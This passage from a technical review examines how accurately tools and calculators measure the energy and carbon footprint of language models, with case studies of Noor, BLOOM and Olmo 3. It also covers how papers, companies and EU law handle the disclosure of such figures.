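The calculator-style estimate was up to 40% too high for small models, which left much of the GPU unused, and up to 40% too low for large ones. One 24-billion-parameter language model made the workstation draw 534 watts.

These errors depend heavily on the 300-watt figure, which Fischer took from ML CO2 Impact's list. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) gives the RTX 4090's TDP as 450 watts. With that value, the estimate for the 24-billion-parameter model would be only about 16% too low, but an estimate that was 40% too high would become more than 100% too high. A more accurate TDP would therefore shift the errors without removing them, because no single wattage fits both a small model and a large one.

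CodeCarbon followed the differences between models much more closely, but its readings were consistently 20% to 30% too low. On a machine like Fischer's, a user could correct a CodeCarbon reading by multiplying it by about 1.25 to 1.43.

For nearly all the image classifiers, the error in joules was more than ten times as large on the CPU alone as on the GPU. In the worst case, CodeCarbon's error for the same 1,000 images was 5,225 joules on the CPU and 12 joules on the GPU. The errors are larger partly because a CPU uses much more energy to process the same images, so the same percentage error is a larger number of joules.

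*The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026), which compares small models that extract facts from documents, accepts that its CodeCarbon readings are 20% to 30% too low. It argues that the ranking of the models still holds because the shortfall is the same for all of them. That is reasonable for two models on the same GPU, but less safe when the paper compares a program running on the CPU with a model running on the GPU. The paper acknowledges that the measured gap between those two includes the error in CodeCarbon's CPU estimate.

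All of Fischer's measurements come from one desktop computer, so the 20% to 30% may not apply to servers, which have more fans, memory and processors.

### Servers

Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?*, compared seven tools on several French machines, some of which had power meters. They trained two image models, one for about a minute and the other for about two hours. On Grid5000, a research cluster, CodeCarbon's readings were 80% and 96% of the meter's, and Carbontracker's were about 65%. CodeCarbon's 96% may be partly luck, because the version they tested still used an old, high estimate for memory, which could have offset the parts it didn't count.

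They also found that the tools used very different default power values for unrecognised processors. CodeCarbon used 85 watts, Eco2AI 100 and Cumulator 250, which is the TDP of a GPU.

More recent measurements suggest that no single correction works for every server. *Trading Joules for Options* (2026) compared three kinds of sensor on servers compiling the Linux operating system, a job that uses only the CPU. The CPU and memory counters that trackers rely on recorded 58% to 68% of the energy that a metered power strip did. Their share was lowest in the jobs that used the CPU least, because the fans and other parts still drew a fixed amount of power.

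GPU readings alone can give a poor estimate of a server's total energy use. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) predicted the total from these readings while language models split across several GPUs answered prompts. The predictions were wrong by an average of 28% to 44%, depending on the model, because GPUs spend varying amounts of time waiting for each other while the rest of the server keeps drawing power.

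The gaps between measurements are widest for small jobs on large servers. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes a training job that ran alone on a server and used 54.5 kilojoules according to the GPU's sensor, but 210.9 according to the server's own meter. Multiplying the GPU reading by 1.74, the factor that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3, would have given 95 kilojoules, less than half of the measured total. The factor is too low when one GPU does a little work in a server whose other parts are mostly idle.

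Metering the whole server solves this only if one person is using it. On a shared server in the same paper, the meter's reading was about 11 times too high for a single job because it included the energy used by everyone else's work.

Large computing centres often have energy meters in each server. In *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (Ezeani, Friday and colleagues, 2026), the team behind Green Algorithms describes a dashboard that uses these meters' readings where they exist and estimates the rest from job records. But the meters can be inaccurate. In *Trading Joules for Options*, the server's meter read 7% lower than the power strip on average, and most individual readings were between 16% below and 2% above the power strip's.

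### The sensors inside the chips

A tracker can't be more accurate than the sensors it reads. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that Intel's CPU counters are usually accurate on modern processors, because they use measurements instead of a model. On one server with two Blackwell GPUs, Luo and colleagues found that the CPU counters and the server's own CPU sensor differed by at most 0.6%. This comparison covers only the CPU, so it doesn't contradict the large shortfalls for whole servers.

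GPU sensors are less dependable. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. For the 20 or so they had physical access to, they placed a meter between the power supply and the card and recorded the card's power draw 5,000 times a second. The built-in power readings were usually within 5% of the meter's when the load was steady. Nvidia claimed an accuracy of 5 watts in its documentation, but a 5% error on a 700-watt GPU is 35 watts.

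The error in a GPU's power readings is nearly constant for any one chip, because it comes from small differences between the resistors used to measure the current. It is therefore safe to compare two programs on the same GPU, but riskier to compare two GPUs, since one may read 5% high and the other 5% low.

Timing causes larger errors. The A100 and H100 update their power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading may cover only the most recent 25 milliseconds. If a GPU repeatedly draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 100 watts for 75, its true average is 175 watts, but the sensor could report 400 or 100, depending on which part of the cycle it measures. In one test, Yang and colleagues ran the same short program several times on an A100, and the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. By default, newer cards also report an average over the past second, so the reading for a very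 short program partly reflects what the GPU was doing before the program started.

Yang and colleagues measured nine ordinary programs, including BERT. When they ran each program once and accepted the reported power, their energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They cut the error to about 5% by repeating each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds, adding short pauses so that the sensor caught different parts of the work, and discarding the first readings.

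Most NLP training runs last for hours, so the sensor's brief measurement windows fall on every part of the work and the timing errors largely average out, though the 5% error remains. Timing matters much more for a single prompt, which may take less than a second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* therefore relies on the GPU's cumulative energy counter and uses the one-second power readings only as a rough check.

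*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* reports that Nvidia's data centre cards have that counter, but most of the workstation and consumer cards that university groups own don't. The paper's software records which sensor produced each energy figure and never counts a zero as a measurement, which would have caught the fault in Energy Usage.

Some new machines have even fewer sensors. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) inspected a desktop computer built around an Nvidia Blackwell GPU and an Arm CPU, and found a power sensor for the GPU but none for the CPU or memory. No tracker can measure the power those parts use, whatever its settings.

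### Calculators checked against developers' own figures

Patterson and colleagues tested two calculators in April 2021 on the Transformer models, T5, GPT-3 and other models for which they had the developers' measurements. ML CO2 Impact's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the emissions calculated from those measurements, averaging 0.92. Green Algorithms' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times, averaging 1.48.

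ML CO2 Impact was probably more accurate in this test than it would be on unfamiliar chips. Its developers had replaced their power figures for two generations of TPU with those measured by Patterson and colleagues, so the calculator and the benchmark shared some data. Both calculators also had to use the nearest region on their lists, and neither counted clean power purchases, which could lower the result up to tenfold.

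A calculator's estimate can also change with the user's inputs. The paper that introduced Green Algorithms put Meena, a Google chatbot, at 164 tonnes of CO2e. Patterson and colleagues got 85 tonnes from the online version when they entered Virginia as the location. Their own figure, from measurements in Georgia, was 96 tonnes.

Estimates for querying a model have errors of similar size. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* compared its formula for the energy a query uses with sensor readings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found an average error of about 40%, mainly because the GPU's workload varied.

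EcoLogits, the library for models behind an API, did better in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public services. Over 31 test runs of four open models, the energy CodeCarbon measured was typically 0.9 times what EcoLogits had estimated. But CodeCarbon doesn't measure energy at the wall, and if its readings were also 20% to 30% too low on these machines, EcoLogits' estimates were typically 11% to 22% too low rather than slightly too high. The four models' sizes are public, so the benchmark doesn't show how much error is added when a model's size has to be guessed.

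### The 88-fold overestimate

The largest known error in an NLP footprint estimate came from misunderstanding the experiment. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer, in which Google's software tried thousands of model designs, would have emitted 284 tonnes of CO2e. Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, later recalculated it as 3.2 tonnes.

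Strubell and colleagues started from a correct number. Across about 15,000 designs, the search had taken 979 million training steps. They assumed that each step trained a full-size model, the larger version of the Transformer, which needs eight P100 GPUs:

8 GPUs × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours per step = 2.19 million GPU-hours

Google had in fact used a proxy task, a smaller version of the problem that indicates which designs are promising. The proxy trained a smaller model, which cut the time per step by a factor of 2.3. It also processed an eighth as much text per step, so it needed one chip instead of eight. Together these reduce the computation needed for the search by a factor of about 18.7.

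| Calculation | Chip-hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size model on P100s, average US data centre | 2.19 million | 284 t |
| Proxy task on P100s, average US data centre | 0.12 million | 15.2 t |
| Proxy task on Google's TPUs in Georgia | 0.03 million | 3.2 t |

The remaining factor of nearly five comes from the equipment. The TPU v2 did about 3.3 times as much work per joule on this task as the P100, and the Georgia data centre had a PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58. Georgia's electricity was slightly more carbon-intensive than the US average, so the location did not reduce the total.

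Only the 18.7-fold factor comes from a mistake about the experiment. Strubell and colleagues were estimating what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre. A university repeating it there wouldn't have had Google's TPUs. The 88-fold figure is the right correction for Google's emissions, but it overstates how wrong Strubell and colleagues were on their own question.

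The original estimate may have been less than 18.7 times too high. Strubell and colleagues used 189 watts for a P100 and its share of the server, while Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271. At 271 watts, the proxy task in an average data centre would have emitted about 22 tonnes, and the original estimate would have been 13 times too high.

Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the misreading was understandable, because the details needed to work out the search's true emissions were scattered over several parts of the paper describing it. Press reports then added to the confusion by presenting the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. A search normally happens once, and many models can reuse its result. Google's use of the Evolved Transformer design in Meena saved about 48 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

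### Outside estimates of recent models

Estimates can also be far too low. Anthony and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 85 tonnes of CO2e, while Patterson and colleagues calculated 552 tonnes from OpenAI's own measurements of speed and power.

For the newest commercial models, outsiders often don't know the number of arithmetic operations either, and must infer it from price, speed or abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that such guesses are usually too high. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. The company has clarified that this count includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

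Anthropic had made a similar correction before. Willison (2025) quotes a writer's note that the company had got in touch to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

An error in the number of operations causes a proportional error in the estimated footprint. At the rate Schneider and colleagues found for Google's v5p chips, 283 g for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations would emit about 28,000 tonnes. If the run had actually taken a fifth as many operations, that estimate would be more than 22,000 tonnes too high.

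Kaplan's statement can't replace those estimates, because it gives an upper limit for most of the models but no figure for any of them, and it leaves out the chips, their power draw and the electricity grid. Laboratories usually keep training figures secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a drawback, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports.

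## Footprints of whole language model projects

Even a perfect measurement of a training run leaves out much of a language model project's emissions. Emissions also come from collecting and cleaning text, testing designs, failed runs, flights to meetings and machines left on between jobs, and, after release, from other people running the model on their own hardware. In the few projects whose developers counted most of these sources, the final training runs accounted for between about 4% and 65% of the footprint.

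### Data, flights and two grids: Noor

In 2022, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn developed Noor, a set of four Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) estimates the whole project's carbon footprint at 36.5 tonnes of CO2e.

| Activity | Place | Carbon intensity | Electricity | Emissions |
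|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing and moving data | Bahrain | 1,188 g/kWh | 3.5 MWh | 4.2 t |
| Cleaning text | Netherlands | 410 g/kWh | 2.35 MWh | 0.96 t |
| Small-scale experiments | Luxembourg | 60 g/kWh | 10.7 MWh | 0.65 t |
| Training the smallest model | Luxembourg | 60 g/kWh | 2.1 MWh | 0.13 t |
| Training the three larger models | UAE | 600 g/kWh | 39.5 MWh | 23.7 t |
| Laptops and screens | France and UAE | 56 and 600 g/kWh | 1 MWh | 0.4 t |
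| Flights | | | | 6.4 t |

Training therefore produced 65% of the emissions, flights 18%, storage 12%, and research (the experiments and text cleaning) 4%. Much of this pattern comes from differences in the grids' carbon intensity. Research used 22% of the project's electricity, but most of it ran on Luxembourg's lower-carbon grid. The experiments alone would have emitted 6.4 tonnes in the UAE, as much as the flights did. Training the three larger models in Luxembourg would have emitted about 2.4 tonnes instead of 23.7.

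Lakim and colleagues estimated energy use from specifications, without metering. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives 1.17 × 10^22 for the largest model and its 150 billion tokens. An A100 GPU sustained about 100 trillion useful operations per second, so the run needed 33,000 GPU-hours. They multiplied this by rated power, 400 watts per GPU plus 70 watts for its share of the host processors, and by a PUE of 1.5 for the data centre in the UAE or 1.35 for Luxembourg.

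The storage figure is less certain than the training figure. Moving data between sites took 1.8 of the 3.5 MWh, and Lakim and colleagues applied Bahrain's very high carbon intensity to all of it, although the data crossed networks in several countries. Most of the data came from 21 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team cleaned and kept the text in every language its software supported, so later projects could reuse it. Assigning all of the storage emissions to Noor is therefore a cautious choice.

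The flights were three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi by four scientists, at 527 kg per person per trip. Emissions from travel can exceed those from computing by a much larger margin than this. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that flights to two large machine learning conferences in 2019 emitted 10 to 100 times as much as training all the models in their paper.

According to Lakim and colleagues, running all the computations in France would have cut Noor's total to 14.9 tonnes, 42% of it from flights. That total is correct only if the data stay in Bahrain and the text cleaning stays in the Netherlands. Moving both to France would bring the total to about 10 tonnes, nearly two-thirds of it from flights.

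The assessment leaves out emissions from hardware manufacturing and counts those from use after release separately. At the rates in the section on hardware, manufacturing would add between 0.4 tonnes (GPUs only) and 1.8 tonnes (a whole cluster) for the project's 76,900 GPU-hours.

### Idle machines and trial models: BLOOM

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model from BigScience, a year-long workshop of over a thousand researchers. Its final training took 118 days on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, where the grid's carbon intensity was 57 g/kWh. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, divided the run's emissions into three parts:

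| Part | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic power (GPUs doing the training) | 24.7 t | 49% |
| Idle power (everything needed to keep the machines on) | 14.6 t | 29% |
| Manufacturing | 11.2 t | 22% |
| Total | 50.5 t | |

Luccioni and colleagues calculated BLOOM's dynamic power consumption by multiplying 1.08 million GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 watts. They measured idle consumption by switching on the cluster, Jean Zay, in stages. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW. Jean Zay has a PUE of 1.2, but they used the staged measurement because PUE counts a server's idle draw as computing.

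However, the two electricity figures overlap, because a GPU's rated power includes its idle draw, which the staged measurement counts again. The whole system drew 200 kW during training, or about 564 MWh and 32 tonnes over the run, compared with the 39 tonnes in the table. A better total is probably about 43 tonnes.

The final run also used less than half of the workshop's computing. Counting dynamic power only, all of BigScience's jobs on Jean Zay emitted 66.3 tonnes. The final model accounted for 37% of this, a 104-billion-parameter trial model for 23%, smaller models for 31%, and evaluation, data processing and other tasks for 9%. BigScience released several of the smaller models for others to use.

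Luccioni and colleagues give 123.8 tonnes for the whole workshop, including idle power and manufacturing. But their components add up to about 141 tonnes: 66.3 from dynamic power, 35.9 from manufacturing, and the rest from idle power, assuming it was in the same proportion to dynamic power as in the final run. Neither total includes travel, manufacturing the network and cooling equipment, or use of the released models.

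### Failed and exploratory runs: OLMo and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has assessed its own models twice. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted 493 tonnes of carbon emissions for a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Final training runs accounted for 312 tonnes, 813 development runs for 159 tonnes and hardware manufacturing for 22 tonnes. Development covered searches for good settings, tests of design changes and failed runs.

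*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* bases its estimate on the GPU power of one server, logged several times a second during each run and scaled up to all the servers. Nearly all the runs took place in Texas, at a PUE of 1.2 and a grid carbon intensity of 332 g CO2e/kWh. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained in Iowa, at 1.12 and 352 g CO2e/kWh. The total is a minimum because it covers only GPU power and building overhead. It also includes a 149 MWh run on LUMI, a hydroelectric-powered supercomputer, at zero emissions. On the Texas grid, that run would have emitted 49 tonnes.

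In May 2026 Morrison and colleagues estimated the footprint of Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, at 4,251 tonnes. Development accounted for 2,757 tonnes, data generation for 675, final runs for 647 and manufacturing for 172. The models again trained in Texas at a PUE of 1.2, but this time the researchers multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server. Data generation, in which existing models wrote training examples, ran on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. The researchers assumed 200 watts per processor there and applied the Texas PUE and carbon intensity, so the 675 tonnes is the least reliable of the operational figures.

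Most of the apparent eightfold rise since 2025 is real, but part of it comes from the new server factor. Removing the factor from the 2026 figures makes the two assessments comparable:

| | 2025 assessment | Olmo 3, as published | Olmo 3, without the server factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 312 t | 647 t | 372 t |
| Development | 159 t | 2,757 t | 1,584 t |
| Data generation | not counted | 675 t | 388 t |
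| Manufacturing | 22 t | 172 t | 172 t |
| Total | 493 t | 4,251 t | 2,516 t |

The total footprint rose fivefold, with the same type of GPU and mostly the same data centre. Development grew tenfold and the final runs by a fifth, so a report of the final runs alone would have missed nearly all of the increase.

Development grew because training now has more stages, and each needs its own experiments. It took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining and more than 91% in every later stage. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, took 67,269 GPU-hours, of which the final runs used 1,947. After the shared stages, training the 32-billion-parameter model to reason step by step took 17 times as much electricity as training it to follow instructions. Generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, used 87% of the electricity for the reasoning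 training.

Morrison and colleagues report that development rose from about 50% of computing to 82%, but the rise was steeper because the starting share was lower. In the 2025 assessment, development used 41% of the GPU-hours and emitted half as much as the final runs, or a third of the combined total.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) also found that final training caused a minority of a project's impact, only about 4% for Moshi, a speech and text model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Denain and Wu (2026) used companies' financial disclosures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Morrison and colleagues report their result as 10% to 23% of research computing budgets at three AI companies. Budgets aren't emissions, but finding a similar share with such a different method makes Olmo 3 look typical of current practice. Noor's share was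 65%, probably because the project was small, followed a known recipe and ran its experiments on a low-carbon grid.

| Project | Source of the power figure | Place | PUE | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | rated power | UAE, Luxembourg and others | 1.5 and 1.35 | manufacturing, use |
| BLOOM | rated power, plus measured idle power | France | 1.2, replaced by the idle measurement | travel, network and cooling hardware, use |
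| OLMo (2025) | GPU sensors | Texas and Iowa | 1.2 and 1.12 | rest of the server, travel, hardware transport and disposal, use |
| Olmo 3 | GPU sensors × 1.74 | Texas | 1.2 | travel, use |

### Use after release

None of these totals includes emissions from use after release, because those emissions have no single value for a model that anyone can download. A company that serves its own model can measure the energy this takes, but each user of an open model chooses the hardware, the grid and how many requests to process together, and nobody collects the results.

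In a 2025 assessment, Morrison and colleagues simulated how the timing of requests affects the energy a model uses. They sent 2,400 chat prompts to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on one H100 GPU. The GPU used 0.018 kWh when all the prompts arrived at once and 0.358 kWh, 20 times as much, when they arrived at one per second. Training the model had emitted 52 tonnes. On the Texas grid, emissions from using it would equal that after 20.9 billion requests in the first case and 1.05 billion in the second.

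Location widens the range further. At France's 32 g/kWh, a break-even point of 20.9 billion requests rises to about 217 billion. At India's 695 g/kWh, one of 1.05 billion falls to about 0.5 billion. The break-even point therefore varies by a factor of more than 400 for the same training footprint.

Even 0.5 billion may be too high, because the simulation excludes the electricity that keeps a model loaded between requests. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as a public service for 18 days on 16 A100s in a Google cloud region. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Roughly three-quarters of that electricity kept the model in memory. The service emitted 19 kg a day at the region's 394 g/kWh, and would have emitted less than 3 kg a day on Jean Zay's grid.

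People also modify open models, and each modified version has its own footprint. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, cite 146 documented derivatives of Meta's Llama 3, each needing between 1 and 500 GPU-hours. They suggest that derivatives together could use 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. The 146 documented versions would use at most 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original. Even the low end of the estimated range would take at least 7,700 full fine-tuning runs. There may be that many, since most users never report theirs, but the estimate is a guess about unrecorded work.

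### The forecast that training footprints would shrink

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total footprint of machine learning training would level off and then shrink within the decade. The version published in a journal gives a date, with total emissions Patterson and colleagues expected to decline by 2030. The forecast has a condition, which is that the whole field adopts four practices:

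| Practice | Claimed reduction |
|---|---|
| More efficient models | 5–10 times less computation |
| Processors built for machine learning | 2–5 times better performance per watt |
| Cloud data centres instead of local ones | 1.4–2 times less energy |
| Regions with clean electricity | 5–10 times lower emissions |

As evidence, they calculated that matching the quality of the 2017 Transformer took 83 times less energy in 2021 and emitted 747 times less carbon. Google also measured its electricity use in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% each time.

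The first argument depends on model quality staying fixed, but developers have used cheaper computing to train larger models. The forecast has some support for fixed tasks. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia found no consistent rise in emissions within individual tasks up to 2021, and the emissions of translation models peaked in 2019.

The second argument is weaker than it looks because Google's total electricity use was growing, so a steady share of it means that machine learning's use was growing too. The share also covers both training and answering queries, leaves out hardware manufacturing, and is based on data from before ChatGPT appeared. Moving to a clean grid cuts a company's emissions only once.

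In a 2025 study, Morand and colleagues estimated the training emissions of 234 models by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power, PUE and the average carbon intensity of the developer's country. Where a developer hadn't published the hours, they estimated them from the number of operations, assuming chips reach 27% of peak speed. Emissions per training run rose exponentially from 2013 to 2025, although the chips became steadily more efficient.

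They also simulated cleaner electricity, cutting every grid's carbon intensity by 25% a year from 2019, but emissions still rose. A 25% annual cut offsets energy growth of at most 33% a year, and the energy used by the models in the sample grew faster than that. The simulated cut would make electricity 82% cleaner in 2025 than in 2019, a much faster improvement than the rate of about 12% a year implied by the IEA's forecast for the European Union.

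Individual figures in the study can be far off. It estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with a published 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Such errors matter less for a trend that spans several orders of magnitude. A more serious limit is that the database covers only notable models, so it can't be used to calculate the field's total emissions. The study also leaves out emissions from development, which grew much faster than those from the final runs in the Olmo projects. Including them would probably make the rise steeper.

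Estimates for the largest models have continued to rise. Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* lists 588 tonnes for GPT-3 in 2020, 5,184 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 8,930 for Llama 3.1 in 2024. For xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes, while Epoch AI gives 154,000, assuming 310 million kWh from natural gas. The twofold difference shows how little outsiders know about closed models, but both estimates are more than eight times the Llama 3.1 figure.

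Patterson and colleagues correctly predicted that efficiency would improve enormously, but so far they have been wrong about how developers would use the gains. Their condition was never fully met, since xAI trained Grok 4 on gas power, and the 2030 deadline hasn't passed. Anthropic's recent statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations supports their case, because it suggests that better models no longer always need larger training runs. But that count leaves out experiments and failed runs, so it can't show whether the emissions of whole projects have stopped growing.

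## What papers and companies report, and what a comparable report needs

A few teams have chosen to publish total footprints for projects such as BLOOM and Olmo 3. Most NLP papers give no footprint, and most companies that sell language models publish too little information for anyone else to calculate one.

### How often papers and companies disclose

The standard count of what NLP papers report about their carbon footprint is now four years old. For *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022), Hershcovich, Webersinke and colleagues read a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2021, one of the main NLP conferences. Of these, 28% gave the duration of training or tuning, 3% gave the location of the computing, and none gave energy use or emissions. They counted borderline cases as disclosed, so the first two shares are generous. Because the sample is small, the zero is compatible with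 a true rate of up to about 3%.

In a newer count, *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) used a language model to read all 5,285 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. About 40% reported in some form how much computation their methods needed, and about 1% mentioned sustainability or environmental impact. The share that reported actual emissions is probably lower still, since a paper can mention the subject without giving a figure. They chose the model after a trial on 200 papers, in which the five strongest of eight models agreed on over 90% of the answers. That agreement is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

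The two counts can't establish a trend, because they cover different fields and 0 out of 100 papers is statistically indistinguishable from 1%. In both counts, authors reported computing time or cost far more often than energy or emissions.

Developers who publish models disclose a little more. In 2022, Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, added a field for training emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 0.2% of its repositories use the field. That share understates how often developers disclose training emissions, because many repositories hold copies or compressed versions of existing models, which needed no new training. Among the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads, 5.58% give training emissions. Wang and colleagues estimated the rest from whatever computing details the developers had published, and put the group's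 total at 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, give or take 24,000.

In *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Llopis-Garcia (2026) found no major provider of commercial models that publishes their energy use per token. Google gives a figure for its median prompt, and the French company Mistral gives one for a 400-token reply but doesn't state the prompt's length. None of the three big cloud providers' dashboards breaks emissions down by model.

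### What conferences ask for

Conferences collect this information through checklists that authors submit with their papers. The NeurIPS 2026 organisers reject a paper without review if it has no checklist. Item 8 in the NeurIPS (2026) template covers the type of processor, the memory and the running time. Authors should also estimate their total computing and disclose whether the project needed more than the paper describes, for instance for failed experiments. The item doesn't cover energy, location or emissions.

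NeurIPS (2022) encouraged authors to use an emissions tracker and named three, but the 2026 template has no such line. The same thing happened in NLP, where NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) had accepted estimated energy use as an alternative to the running time. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook does tell researchers to consider whether their work will produce large amounts of greenhouse gas, but it doesn't require a number.

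The ACL conferences, including EMNLP, now share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own form, the *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Question C1 covers the number of parameters, the total computing budget (such as GPU-hours) and the infrastructure. The guidance says the budget should cover all experiments, not just the final runs, and that a rough estimate is better than nothing. Environmental impact appears only as one example under a separate question on the risks of the work.

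Neither checklist requires enough information to calculate a carbon footprint, because researchers can answer every question without naming the country where their experiments ran. Suppose a paper reports 1,000 hours on an A100. At the chip's TDP of 400 watts and a PUE of 1.2, that is 480 kWh, which would emit about 15 kg in France and 325 kg in Poland.

Authors also don't always take the forms seriously. Since EMNLP 2025 the ACL conferences have published each completed checklist with its paper, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 of these checklists and found that 53% of authors had not discussed any potential risks. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than ten words,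 and 281 of 1,809 checklists contained contradictions. Word count is a crude test, since a short explanation can be good. The questions on computing had the best answers, so a question on energy might get better answers than the one on risks.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires model developers to record energy use. This requirement applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* describes as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as GPT, Gemini and Llama. Most NLP experiments don't produce such a model, so the requirement doesn't apply to them.

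The Act requires a provider to document the "known or estimated" energy consumption of its model. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Act doesn't specify how to measure or estimate consumption, and an estimate based on computing resources alone can be far off, as the early one for GPT-3 was.

Llopis-Garcia points out that the Act also doesn't specify which energy use counts. The requirement appears among the details of how the provider developed the model, right after training computation and training time, which suggests that it covers training and development. But it refers to the "energy consumption of the model", and elsewhere the Act specifies training when it means only training.

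The documentation goes to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to customers or the public. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand it and to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also become a provider. It then documents only its own modification, under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025).

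| | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and hours | yes | yes | training computation and time |
| Energy | no | no | yes, measured or estimated |
| Location | no | no | no |
| Emissions | only as an example of a risk | no | no |
| Failed runs | yes | whether they added computing | unclear |
| Who can read it | everyone | everyone | regulators |

The details may still change. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the energy duty or its dates. The Commission can specify how providers measure energy, and it has asked standards bodies for a standard on energy-efficient model development. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, those bodies haven't delivered the standard, so there are no detailed documentation requirements yet.

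In spring 2026 the Commission also consulted on how to measure energy in training and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the answers will inform a measurement framework and possibly a public label for energy and emissions. A label would give customers energy information that only regulators now receive under the Act, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one.

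EU rules on company sustainability reports can also apply to developers with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Where climate change is material, these companies must disclose their suppliers' emissions by category. From 2027, revised standards also call for them to list purchased cloud computing and data centre services separately, where applicable. A developer that trains on rented servers would report those emissions there, but a company total doesn't show the emissions from any one model.

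### The arguments over disclosure

Without disclosed figures, customers and researchers can't choose a lower-carbon option. Llopis-Garcia estimates that the footprint of using a model varies twelvefold between classes of model and ninefold between regions. A company that buys model access usually calculates its footprint by multiplying its spending by an average factor for the whole IT sector. This gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate, but the size of the gap is uncertain because Llopis-Garcia hasn't tested the physical estimate against metered energy. Whatever the size of the gap, the spending-based figure doesn't change if the company switches model or region.

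Supporters also argue that disclosure holds researchers and companies to account. McGinness and colleagues want every paper to state the carbon dioxide its experiments emitted, and compare this to keeping a food diary, which can lead people to eat better. They offer no evidence that reporting has a similar effect in computing. There is better evidence that records show where emissions come from. The Olmo 3 team could show how much more development emitted than the final runs only because it had counted both. ENS-PSL's policy brief *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* says that technology companies restrict access to data that would clarify how much AI consumes.

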